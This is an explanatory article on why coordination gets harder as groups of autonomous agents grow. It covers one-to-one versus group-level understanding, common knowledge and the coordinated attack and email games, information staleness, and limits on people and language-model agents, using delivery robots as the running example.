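# Why coordination is harder among many autonomous systems than in small human teams: one-to-one and group-level understanding

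## What it means for one agent to understand another

In multi-agent coordination, several agents each choose their own actions and fit them together. An agent can be a person, a robot or a computer program, and "AI agent" now usually means a language model that uses software tools over many steps. In a small team, each agent can often follow what every other agent wants, can do and is doing. In a large group, no agent can follow all the others, so each has to rely on less detailed knowledge of the group.

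In a hypothetical depot, 5 delivery robots share 2 charging bays. Each robot picks its own jobs and decides when to recharge. Robot A can see that robot B is nearly out of charge and that robot C has just left on a long delivery, so A puts off charging and lets B go first. If the depot had 500 robots and 200 bays, charging would be no scarcer, because there would be as many bays per robot. But A could not track the other 499 robots, so it would have to decide when to charge from rougher information, such as how full the bays usually are at that hour.

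The shared bays create a dependency between tasks, meaning that how one agent does its task affects whether or how another can do its own. Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". If every robot had its own bay, the robots would not need to coordinate charging. For shared resources, Malone and Crowston list several methods, including first-come-first-served, a fixed order of priority, a manager's decision and bidding. The methods differ in how much a robot has to know. Under first-come-first-served, it only has to see the queue. To let robot B go first because B's battery is nearly empty, robot A has to know B's battery level.

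### One-to-one and group-level understanding

The distinction between one-to-one and group-level understanding comes from Johnson, Hourizi and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework to Manage the Complex Organization of Collaborating*, a University of Bath paper on autonomous systems. In smaller groups, they write, each actor can often follow every other actor's goals, activities, tasks, resources and capabilities, which they call 1:1 understanding. They describe a small group as "five or less" actors in one place with clear tasks, and consider smooth collaboration difficult even there. In a large group, an actor understands these things about only some of the others and also needs a "more abstract or group-level understanding".

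One-to-one understanding is one agent's knowledge of the goals, capabilities and activities of another particular agent, such as knowing that robot B is at 8% charge and heading for bay 1. Group-level understanding is knowledge of a group, or of a kind of member, that does not require knowing each member. Examples are knowing that about 30 robots come to charge just after noon, or that the tall robots take twice as long to charge.

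One-to-one and group-level understanding can coexist. In the depot of 500, robot A may know the four robots that work its own aisle as well as it would in a depot of 5. Johnson and colleagues state that some one-to-one understanding survives in large groups, but not between every pair. They add that each actor still has to know in detail its own objectives, its local managers, subordinates and contacts, how to reach each of them, and when a change of roles puts somebody new in one of those positions. As a group grows, the share of pairs that know each other falls, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of robots.

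Computer science has a more formal version of the same contrast. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes in some of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its current goal. Most of the methods they survey predict one agent at a time, and a program facing several agents keeps a separate model of each. For predicting actions, this works if the agents choose independently, given the history H that the modelling agent has observed:

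P(B's action and C's action | H) = P(B's action | H) × P(C's action | H)

When the choices are correlated, a group model that predicts them jointly may work better. Suppose B and C both go to charge whenever their manufacturer's server sends a signal, which happens half the time and which A cannot see. With separate models, A gives each robot a 50% chance of going to charge and therefore a 25% chance that both go. The true chance that both go is 50%. Group-level understanding can therefore include a correlation that 1:1 understanding of each robot leaves out, even when both individual models are accurate.

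### What the 2010 framework proposes

Johnson and colleagues sort problems by diversity and complexity, so size is not the only source of difficulty in their account. They consider a problem more complex the more its solution has to emerge from the teamwork instead of following from rules. The two dimensions give four regions, each with its own way of collaborating.

| | Limited diversity | High diversity |
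|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | P1: simple coordination | P3: structured collaboration |
| **High complexity** | P2: self-coordinating groups | P4: dynamic collaboration |

Five robots on fixed routes would be in P1. If the same five had to work out together how to clear a blocked aisle, with no written rule to follow, they would be in P2. A depot with robots of many makes, all on fixed routes, would be in P3. The paper is about P4, where diverse and complex parts affect one another, as they would if the jobs, routes and robots all kept changing during the shift. The scheme includes the number of agents only as part of a problem's "extent", which it combines with the problem's diversity. It therefore cannot distinguish a depot that is hard to run because it has 500 robots from one that is hard to run because it has 20 makes of robot.

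They suggest two ways of coping. The first is to describe goals, activities and states more abstractly, so that there is less variation to keep up with, though they caution that losing all of the variation may not be desirable. For example, Robot A might record only how many robots in each aisle will need charging soon, but that count would not identify a robot with a failing battery. The second is to divide the work into parts and deal with each part only through a middle manager or gatekeeper, a member who handles the part's contact with everybody else. The rest of the group may then lose awareness of what is happening inside the part, and the gatekeeper can become a bottleneck.

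This framework is conceptual. The authors mention that their wider research programme tests the benefits of collaborating systems, but the paper contains no experiment or simulation and leaves to future work whether its requirements are valid or useful. It is a good source for the definitions but gives no evidence that 1:1 understanding stops working at any particular group size. "Five or less" describes an easy case rather than a measured threshold.

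### How quickly knowledge of another agent goes out of date

Different parts of what robot A knows about robot B go out of date at different rates. B's capabilities, such as how much it can carry, change when somebody repairs it, damages it or updates its software, so A's knowledge of them might stay accurate for weeks. B's goal lasts as long as its current job. Its activity, meaning where it is and what it is doing, can change within seconds. Johnson and colleagues list resources separately, and these can be as lasting as capabilities, like the size of B's battery, or change by the minute, like its charge.

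These rates determine how much work it takes to stay up to date. If A checks B's capabilities once per eight-hour shift, its goal every 20 minutes and its activity every 5 seconds, it makes 1, 24 and 5,760 checks per shift, respectively, for B alone. The numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, knowledge of activities is the first part of 1:1 understanding to become impractical to maintain as a group grows, and knowledge of capabilities is the last. A robot in the large depot could plausibly know what each of the other 499 can do without knowing what most of them are doing.

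Researchers on human teams make a similar distinction. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas treat a team's knowledge of facts, including who holds which position, and its knowledge of the steps in a task as static. They contrast these with strategic knowledge, such as what to do when a plan fails or information is missing, which a team updates as events unfold.

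Two things complicate this understanding. First, the other agent may be learning. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour because tracking changes added complexity. If B builds models of its neighbours and acts on them, its behaviour can change while its hardware and job stay the same. Second, information can stop being useful while remaining true. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how goals, plans and roles can stay in a team's records while their current significance changes. For example, B's job may still read "deliver to dock 4" an hour after dock 4 closed. Lindley and colleagues based their framework on earlier research, two studies of teams at work and their own experience of working with AI agents, and they have not yet tested it.

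### Common ground and shared mental models

1:1 understanding is easy to confuse with two older ideas from psychology. The first is common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991) describe in *Grounding in Communication* as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions". Their example is a piano duet. The players have to coordinate content, by playing the same piece, and process, by matching each other's entrances, loudness and tempo. They cannot begin without a great deal of common ground.

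Both agents share common ground, whereas 1:1 understanding can run in one direction. Robot A might track B with a camera and know exactly where B is going while B has no information about A. A can then keep out of B's way, but it cannot count on B to make room. Common knowledge, the strictest form of mutual knowledge, requires much more than two agents each knowing the same fact. Common ground can also rest on group-level understanding, without personal acquaintance. Two paediatricians who have never met can take a large body of vocabulary and practice for granted as soon as each knows that the other is a paediatrician.

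The second idea is the shared mental model, which is organised knowledge that team members hold in similar form. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) summarises a 1993 proposal by Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse that effective teams share four such models. These cover the equipment, the task, how the team interacts (including who is responsible for what), and the team members' knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses. Only the last is close to 1:1 understanding, since two robots could share a perfect model of the charging procedure without having any information about each other.

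Teammates do not need to share all their knowledge. Stout and colleagues give the example of a two-seat fighter aircraft, where the pilot does not need to know in detail how the navigator's radar works, but should know when it is failing to supply crucial flight information so that the pilot can supply it instead. They also describe a 1952 study in which Hemphill and Rush gave members of B-29 bomber crews a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven crewmates. Members who scored higher also received better ratings for how they performed as crews. The study supports the idea that knowing about one's teammates helps, but the exam tested knowledge of each position's duties, which would be the same whoever held the position.

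Lim and Klein faced a related problem when they studied 71 combat teams of seven or eight soldiers in the Singapore Army. An earlier laboratory method had asked each participant to describe the ideal sequence of actions for every member of the team. Lim and Klein judged this workable for teams of three or fewer but far too demanding for teams as large as theirs. Instead, they asked soldiers to rate how closely pairs of general statements were related. One statement was "Team members are aware of other team members' abilities". Three weeks later, assessors rated each team's performance on six military tasks. Teams whose members had more similar mental models did better, and so did teams whose models were more accurate, judged against those of experienced officers. Similar models aren't necessarily accurate, since a whole team can agree on the wrong priorities. None of the ratings concerned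 a particular teammate, so the result is evidence about understanding the team but provides little evidence about 1:1 understanding.

The overall link between this kind of knowledge and performance is moderate. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, pooled 107 studies of 7,778 human teams, covering both shared mental models and members' knowledge of who knows what. After correction for measurement error, the correlation with team performance was .35, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation in performance. It varied widely between settings, with an estimated 80% of true correlations between .16 and .54. The correlation was lower in teams with a clear formal leader (.28) than in largely self-managing ones (.35). Niler and colleagues take this as support for the idea that clear authority can partly replace shared understanding, which would be encouraging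 for large groups. The evidence is weak because only 13 samples had a clear leader and the two confidence intervals overlap.

### Two differences in one comparison

A team of 5 people and a fleet of 500 robots differ in both the number and the kind of agents. If the fleet coordinates worse, either difference could be the reason. Finding the effect of size requires comparing 5 robots with 500, or a few people with many, while finding the effect of kind requires comparing people and machines in groups of the same size. Johnson and colleagues do not separate the two effects. Their account of small groups draws partly on studies of people working together, and they apply their account of large groups to machines.

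In some ways machines should be easier to understand than people. Malone and Crowston wrote in 1994 that the incentives of a program module are usually easy to describe and completely under a programmer's control, while people's motives are often extremely complex. This is less true of programs that learn their behaviour from data. Still, 500 robots running identical software might be more predictable than 50 people, because robot A can work out what robot B will do by computing what it would do itself with B's battery and job.

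Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Shaikh and colleagues had language models write turns in existing dialogues. The models produced fewer grounding acts than people did. Grounding acts are the questions and acknowledgements speakers use to check that they have understood each other. The models appeared to presume common ground that nobody had established. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues more broadly that agentic AI strains premises that researchers developed for human teams and for more predictable systems. Five language-model agents might therefore coordinate worse than five people for reasons unrelated to group size. If they do, the performance of 500 agents has to be compared with that of five agents, because a comparison with five people would count the same shortfall as an effect of size.

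## Knowing the same thing and knowing it together

To coordinate, agents sometimes need to know what other agents know, as well as facts about the world. Suppose charging bay 1 breaks down and every robot in the depot learns this from a private message. Each robot knows about the breakdown, but none knows that the others do. Robot A may know robot B's exact battery level, job and position and still be unable to tell whether B has read the message and will look for another bay.

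In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define knowledge in a way that suits machines. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, given what it has observed. The agent need not be aware that it knows the fact or compute anything to know it, so agents know more under this definition than they could use in practice. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) apply the same approach to people who supervise machines, and argue that models of these people have to limit how many inferences a person can make at one moment.

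For a group, Halpern and Moses distinguish several states of knowledge of a fact φ. The table gives the four that matter most here.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge, Dφ | Someone who knew everything the members know would know φ | B knows that bay 1 fails above 40°C and C knows that it is at 45°C, but neither knows that it has failed |
| Everyone knows, Eφ | Each member knows φ | Every robot has read a private message about bay 1 |
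| Iterated knowledge, Eᵏφ | "Everyone knows that" applies k times to φ | For k = 2, every robot also knows that all the others have read the message |
| Common knowledge, Cφ | Eᵏφ is true for every k | A loudspeaker announces the failure to all the robots, and each knows that all of them can hear it |

If a group has common knowledge of φ, then Eᵏφ holds at every level k, where Eφ means that everyone knows φ, E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. Each level implies the ones below it, and Eφ implies Dφ, which means that the group could deduce φ by pooling what its members know. The reverse implications do not hold in general, but common knowledge, Eᵏφ, Eφ and Dφ are all equivalent if the agents' knowledge consists of whatever is in one shared memory.

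The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1969 that common knowledge can arise from a public event, such as the loudspeaker announcement. His account addresses the problem that each agent seems to have to learn infinitely many new facts, as Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi note in *Common knowledge revisited*, which looks impossible for a finite mind or machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out Lewis's account formally. In this account, everyone knows that the event happened, anyone who knows this also knows that everyone else does, and everyone can infer φ from it. If the agents also know that they all draw the same conclusions, every further level follows from the event, so nobody has to think through the levels one by one.

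The economist Robert Aumann gave an equivalent test in 1976. It starts with the situations that A cannot rule out, adds those that B could not rule out if one of them were real, and keeps going through the agents until no new situations appear. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation on the final list.

### The coordinated attack problem

In the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either loses if it attacks alone. Their generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by sending messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will.

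General A sends General B the message "Attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, and B would not attack without the message. B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows the plan, but B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A would not attack without it. If A confirms the acknowledgement, A has the same doubt about the confirmation. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge.

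No other exchange of messages would solve the problem. Suppose some protocol works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. That number can't be zero, because B would never have heard of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The protocol guarantees that both attack or neither does, so the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

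Halpern and Moses proved two results that explain this. First, under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, if delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become so without them. (If everyone has the same clock, for example, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.) Generals with a correct protocol therefore never attack, even when every messenger gets through. The second result also holds if every message is sure to arrive but might take any length of time.

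The problem arises with only two agents, so group size does not cause it. It also depends on requiring certainty that both generals will attack. Halpern and Moses point out that, with suitable assumptions about message delivery, it is easy to design a protocol under which, if one general attacks, the other very probably does too.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even a very long exchange of confirmations, which still falls short of common knowledge, can be no better than exchanging nothing. The following version is set in the depot and uses the payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

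Two robots have to meet to lift a crate, which is at dock 1 with probability 51% and at dock 2 with probability 49%. Only A can see which. Each robot scores 2 if they meet at the crate and 0 if they meet at the wrong dock. A robot alone at dock 1 scores 0, and a robot alone at dock 2 scores −4. If the crate is at dock 2, A automatically sends B a message, B automatically acknowledges it, A acknowledges that, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Both robots maximise their expected scores, and the reasoning goes as follows:

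1. If the crate is at dock 1, A sends nothing and goes there.
2. If B receives nothing, the crate is more likely to be at dock 1, with A on its way there. B goes to dock 1.
3. If A sends a message and hears nothing back, either the message got lost, with probability ε, or the reply did, with probability ε(1 − ε). The chance that it was the message is 1/(2 − ε), which is just over half, and in that case B goes to dock 1. A would therefore expect less than ½ × (−4) + ½ × 2 = −1 from dock 2, while dock 1 gives it 0. A goes to dock 1 even though it knows that the crate is at dock 2.
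4. If B has acknowledged one message and hears nothing more, the same calculation sends B to dock 1. It then applies to A after two messages, to B after two, and so on without limit.

If 1 message in 100 gets lost, an exchange lasts 100 messages on average, and the robots still miss the crate. Rubinstein found this paradoxical, since most people would surely go to dock 2 after a few confirmations. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Harvey Lederman argued in 2018 that people can coordinate because they do not take one another to be perfectly rational. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will go to dock 2 against its own interest, they can meet there after finitely many messages. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) concludes more broadly that common knowledge is a feature of ideally rational people, whose behaviour does not predict ours. On either view, the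 game may describe people less well than it describes programs that maximise expected scores exactly and expect other programs to do the same.

### Private messages and public announcements

The number of messages depends on the size of the group. Suppose only robot A knows that bay 1 has failed. A tells the n − 1 other robots, each of them acknowledges to A, and A then confirms to each that everyone has acknowledged. Suppose also that every message arrives, although no robot can count on this.

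| Step | Total messages, 5 robots | Total messages, 500 robots | State reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tells the others | 4 | 499 | Eφ |
| The others acknowledge | 8 | 998 | Still Eφ, though A now knows that everyone knows |
| A confirms | 12 | 1,497 | E²φ |
| The others acknowledge again | 16 | 1,996 | Still E²φ |
| A confirms again | 20 | 2,495 | E³φ |

The acknowledgements alone do not establish E²φ because B does not see C's acknowledgement. In a group of three or more, establishing Eᵏφ this way takes (2k − 1)(n − 1) messages, and no number of such messages establishes Cφ. If each robot sent its acknowledgement to all the others, the group could establish E²φ in two steps, but this would take n(n − 1) messages in total, or 20 for 5 robots and 249,500 for 500.

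Losing at least one message also becomes more likely. If each message independently has a 99% chance of arriving, the first four all get through 96% of the time, but the first 499 all get through less than 1% of the time. A could resend the message to any robot that had not acknowledged it, but this would take more messages and more time.

Anyone who hears a public announcement also learns that the others have heard it. Halpern and Moses show why this matters with a puzzle about children playing in mud, each of whom can see every forehead but their own. Suppose only Alice and Bob have muddy foreheads. Both already know that somebody is muddy, but Alice doesn't know whether Bob knows, because if she is clean, he sees no mud. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy and asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Nobody can. If Alice were clean, Bob would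 have said yes, so when the father asks again, Alice knows that she is muddy, and Bob reasons in the same way. With k muddy children, all k answer yes the kth time he asks. Telling each child the same fact privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped.

In the depot, one loudspeaker announcement can create common knowledge among 500 robots as well as among 5, provided it is already common knowledge that the announcement reaches all of them within a known time. Uncertainty about timing can prevent this. Suppose a message from robot A to robot B arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and does not state when A sent it. Halpern and Moses show that each further level of "A knows that B knows" then takes another second, so A and B never reach common knowledge. If the message did state the time and the robots had perfectly synchronised clocks, they would have common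 knowledge of the message one second after A sent it.

Real clocks and channels are never perfect, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither practical computer systems nor people can attain common knowledge of a new fact. A reliable broadcast that all recipients get within ε seconds of one another produces a weaker state, ε-common knowledge, which is enough for actions that must happen within ε seconds of one another but not for exactly simultaneous ones. Robots that only have to avoid a broken bay can tolerate learning about it a second apart.

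Public meetings of parts of the group may not be enough. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. But some groups can have common knowledge without an announcement. The encyclopedia describes a model by Michael Chwe in which each of four people will join a revolt only if at least three take part, and each knows only their neighbours' willingness. If four links connect them in a square, everyone knows of three willing people, but nobody joins because nobody knows that the others know this. If the four links instead form a triangle with one person attached, the three people in the triangle join because each knows the other two and knows that they know each other. Linking every pair would take 10 links in a group of 5 and 124,750 in a group of 500.

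A fact about the whole group, or a rule that could start a convention, can therefore become public as easily in a large group as in a small one. This is not true of facts about individuals. If all 500 robots announced their jobs, each would have to take in 499 announcements, and do so again whenever the jobs changed.

### Theories of teamwork that require mutual belief

Two influential theories of teamwork in AI require mutual belief, which has the same unlimited levels as common knowledge but with belief in place of knowledge. In the theory of joint intentions from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1991 paper *Teamwork*, team members mutually believe that they have not yet reached their goal and that they all want to reach it. A member who privately finds that the team has reached the goal, cannot reach it, or no longer has a reason to must try to make this mutually believed. If robot B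 is helping four others clear an aisle and discovers that the job is impossible, it should try to establish mutual belief of this among all five robots rather than simply leave.

In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus extended their theory of SharedPlans, which requires a group's members to hold mutual beliefs about the plan and their commitment to it. The members who take on one part of the work can decide how to do it. The others must believe that those members can and will do it, but need not know how.

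Taken literally, both theories run into a version of the coordinated attack problem. The impossibility results do not apply directly, because beliefs can be false. Two robots, A and B, could follow a rule under which A treats a message as mutually believed when A sends it, and B does so when B receives it. Halpern and Moses describe such an "eager" rule for a channel on which every message arrives within ε seconds. A is then wrong for at most ε seconds, though the two robots can act inconsistently during that time, as the sites of a distributed database can when they record a transaction at slightly different moments. If messages can be lost, A's belief may remain false.

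Mutual belief is also harder to establish in large teams because each member's commitment is a separate fact. One announcement can make the goal public to a team of 500 robots, but mutual belief that they are all committed to it requires evidence about each robot.

### When approximate common knowledge is enough

*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes common knowledge as necessary for perfect coordination, which leaves room for coordination that usually succeeds. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced knowledge with belief of at least probability p. A fact is common p-belief if every agent believes it with probability at least p, every agent believes with probability at least p that all the agents do so, and so on through every further level. Common p-belief therefore keeps every level but requires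 only probability p at each, whereas the confirmations in Rubinstein's game make the first levels certain but not the later ones.

This explains why the robots in the electronic mail game would do better without acknowledgements. Suppose A sends B a single message when the crate is at dock 2, and B never replies. If 1 message in 100 gets lost, A is 99% sure that B knows. B has good reason to go to dock 2 whenever it receives a message, and if it does, A can expect 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 from going there too. In this example, A's expected gain stays positive as long as fewer than a third of messages get lost. If A were expecting a reply, silence would be evidence that the message was lost, and A's confidence that B received it would fall from 99% to just under 50%.

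Monderer and Samet show that even with acknowledgements, the robots can have a plan under which they usually meet at the crate. Before the exchange starts, neither robot expects to gain much by abandoning this plan. Once the messages stop, however, the robot still waiting for a reply may have reason to abandon it. The design of the communication can therefore matter more than the number of confirmations. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding choice if message failures are rare enough.

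The approximation becomes harder to sustain as groups grow. The encyclopedia cites a 2017 argument by Cédric Paternotte that common p-belief captures what people ordinarily mean by common knowledge but is less robust when more individuals share it. If each robot independently has some chance of missing an announcement, and the sender wants to be 90% sure that all the others heard it, each robot can miss about 1 announcement in 38 in a depot of 5, but only about 1 in 4,700 in a depot of 500.

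Many tasks do not need every robot to hear an announcement. If each robot in the depot of 500 hears 99% of announcements, the sender has less than a 1% chance of reaching all 499 others. It can be more than 99.9% sure that at least 485 of them heard, though it cannot tell which ones did not. A few robots missing the announcement would ruin a joint lift that needed every robot, but if the announcement was about a broken bay, the few that still went there would hardly disturb the rest.

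## Why no agent in a large group can know all the others

One announcement can tell 500 robots that a bay has failed, but keeping every robot informed about every other takes far more communication and memory. The argument that 1:1 understanding stops working as groups grow has four premises:

1. For every agent to understand every other, a group of n agents needs n(n − 1) models, one for each agent's understanding of each other agent.
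2. Each model needs upkeep, because the agents keep changing what they do.
3. Every agent has a limited capacity for upkeep.
4. To act well, an agent needs current knowledge of all the others.

If all four premises are true, coordination must fail beyond some group size. Premises 1 to 3 show only that no agent can keep up with all the others. Premise 4 is needed to conclude that coordination fails, and it is the weakest of the four.

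### The number of models

For every robot to have a model of every other, a depot of 5 robots needs 20 models and a depot of 500 needs 249,500. Each pair needs two models because A can understand B without B understanding A. The larger depot has 100 times as many robots but needs more than 12,000 times as many models.

These totals exaggerate the burden on any one robot, because each has its own memory and processor, and the number of models it has to keep rises only from 4 to 499. The totals matter when the load falls on something the robots share, such as a radio channel or a budget. Even if all the robots ran identical software, A would still need a separate record of each robot's battery and job.

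### Keeping the models up to date

Suppose every robot changes its activity once a minute and A needs one second to follow each change. If A does nothing else, it can follow 60 others. To follow all the others, A would need 4 seconds per minute in the depot of 5 and 499 seconds per minute in the depot of 500.

In general, the number of robots an agent can keep track of is limited to the time between changes divided by the time it takes to follow one change. For capabilities that change once a month, the limit would be about 2.6 million robots, so the argument applies mainly to activities.

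A's knowledge declines gradually once the group passes the limit. Suppose A checks the others in turn, one per second, and each robot changes activity at random, once a minute on average. A's record of a given robot is then up to date 97% of the time in the depot of 5 and 12% of the time in the depot of 500. In the large depot, about 60 of A's records are correct at any moment, but A can't be sure which ones.

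Being right about every robot at once is much harder than being right about one. If A's information about each robot is 0.6 seconds old, each item is still true with probability exp(−0.01), or about 99%. If the robots change independently, all the items are still true with probability exp(−0.01 × (n − 1)), which is about 96% for 5 robots and 0.7% for 500. With 500 robots, A would need information no more than 5 milliseconds old to reach 96%. At 0.6 seconds, only about 5 of the 499 items are wrong on average, so the low chance of having them all right matters mainly for tasks that a single error can ruin.

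Engineers study this problem as the "age of information", the time since the source produced the latest information a user holds. *Age of Information in Gossip Networks* (Kaswan, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) surveys work on networks in which machines pass updates to one another at random. Much of this work measures age in versions, so a machine holding version 7 when the source is at version 10 is three versions behind. Yates (2021), in *The Age of Gossip in Networks*, showed that if n machines track one source and each can pass updates to all the others, the average age grows only as the logarithm of n.

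If each machine is also a source that all the others track, the machines have to divide the same communication capacity among n streams of updates, and the age of their information grows as n log n. Kaswan and colleagues describe a scheme that reduces this to growth in proportion to n. In each cycle, it spreads one fixed set of versions and holds back newer ones until the next cycle. If these growth rates held exactly, going from 5 machines to 500 would make information about one source about 4 times as old. Information about all the machines would be about 390 times as old, or 100 times as old with the scheme.

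Sending updates more often can leave the recipients with older information. In one example from the survey, a car's sensor readings wait in a queue for its radio, which sends them in order of arrival. The readings that other cars hold are freshest on average when the radio is busy only 53% of the time. If the car produces readings more often, they go stale in the queue, and if it produces them less often, the other cars wait too long for updates.

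### The limits of people

The best-known estimate for people is Dunbar's number, which puts the limit at about 150 stable relationships per person. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar related the group sizes of other primates to the relative size of their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and extrapolated to humans. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* lists time, memory, social motivation and cognitive ability as the constraints behind this limit.

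Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated Dunbar's calculation with larger datasets and two statistical methods. One method gave average human group sizes of 69 to 109, depending on the brain measure, and the other gave 16 to 42. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 4 to 520 for the first method and from 2 to 336 for the second. These figures, like Dunbar's original 150, estimate an average rather than a maximum. They conclude that nobody can derive a cognitive limit on human groups this way, and add that primate data cannot account for the practices and institutions that help people get around the limits of their brains.

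Some studies count people's contacts directly instead of relying on the primate data. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* collects averages from sources that include wedding guest lists, phone records and the households on 43 people's Christmas card lists. These averages range from 78 to 250, with a mean of about 154. In *Modeling Users' Activity on Twitter Networks*, Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani (2011) analysed six months of conversations among 1.7 million users and found that users could maintain at most 100 to 200 stable relationships, even with software to help. But Lindenfors and colleagues cite other studies of human groups that report widely varying numbers.

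Even if Dunbar's number of 150 were right, it would measure something less demanding than 1:1 understanding. People can exchange Christmas cards for decades without knowing what the other person is doing that week. A person can presumably follow the current activities of far fewer than 150 people, but Dunbar's number does not show how many.

### The limits of machines

Machines have no neocortex to limit them, but they run into limits of bandwidth, cost and memory. Connected cars show how engineers deal with limited bandwidth. Each car broadcasts its position and speed to those nearby, and if too many cars broadcast at once, their messages collide. Fouda, Berry and Vukovic (2023), in *Study of BSM Inter-Packet Gap Tails in C-V2X Networks*, describe a rule from SAE, an engineering standards body, that makes each car broadcast less often when it has more neighbours. With the settings in their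 simulations, the rule works as follows:

| Cars within 100 metres | Time between a car's broadcasts | Broadcasts per second from all these cars | Distance a car covers between broadcasts at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 s | 250 | 3 m |
| 100 | 0.4 s | 250 | 12 m |
| 150 | 0.6 s | 250 | 18 m |
| 300 | 0.6 s | 500 | 18 m |

Between 25 and 150 neighbours, the rule makes each car send messages less often as the number of neighbours grows. This keeps the total number of messages constant, but the cars' information about each other gets older. Above 150, the interval between a car's messages stays at 0.6 seconds, so the total rises again.

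Every message a language-model agent reads costs money and takes up space in its context, the text the model can take into account at once. Suppose each agent in a team posts an update of 100 tokens (the word fragments these models process) and all the others read it. In a team of 5, each agent reads 400 tokens per round and the team reads 2,000 in total. In a team of 500, each agent reads 49,900 and the team reads about 25 million. If a million tokens cost $1, a round would cost a fifth of a cent for the small team and $25 for the large one. A context of 512,000 tokens would hold about 1,300 rounds of updates for the small team but only 10 for the large one.

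Even when all the updates fit in its context, an agent still has to work out from them how things stand now. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguishes recall, where the answer appears in the text, from state tracking, where the model has to compute the answer by applying a series of changes. For example, the model tracks balls under cups as the cups swap places, or the number of coins in each pile as coins are added, removed and swapped. Each step is easy, but missing one can make everything after it wrong. At 512,000 tokens, frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were nearly perfect at recall, but on the cups, the coins and a simulated market they often did no better than simple baselines such as random guessing.

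*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with logs from simulated warehouses and software builds. Each log contained 2,048 operations on 16 slots, and many of the operations depended on earlier ones. A typical question was which parcel was currently in a certain slot. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, and another 9 of its answers were cut off at the length limit. Both got all 40 right when given a summary of the current state instead of the log.

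If each robot changes activity once a minute, a depot of 500 produces 2,048 changes in about 4 minutes, while a depot of 5 takes nearly 7 hours. Many of these changes would be easier to follow than those in the warehouse logs, because a robot's latest reported position replaces the one before. Guo and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind, in which a value changed 256 times. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the latest value in all 36 cases, while GPT-4o, an older model, usually gave an outdated one. The result from the warehouse logs applies when the robots' states depend on one another, such as when they pass parcels to each other.

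Both studies concern agents that keep track of others by reading a history. An ordinary program can track cups, coins or parcels without error, but Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code. An agent would avoid much of the problem if it had such a program keep a table of the current state.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A may also need to know what B believes. Suppose both bays are free but B wrongly believes that bay 1 is full. If A knows this, it can predict that B will go to bay 2 and can take bay 1 itself.

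A standard way to model this starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes an agent that acts step by step in a world it can only partly see. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) extends this to interactive POMDPs, in which the agent also assigns probabilities to possible models of the other agents. The beliefs come in levels:

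- **Level 0:** A has beliefs about the bays and treats the other robots as random noise.
- **Level 1:** A also has beliefs about what B believes about the bays.
- **Level 2:** A also has beliefs about what B believes that A believes about the bays.

An agent with unlimited levels could get ever closer to the best action but never finish computing it, so in practice the number of levels has to be limited. If A considers at most M models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. For M = 10, that is about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced the work by sampling the possibilities instead of covering them all, but the number of samples still grew exponentially with the number of levels.

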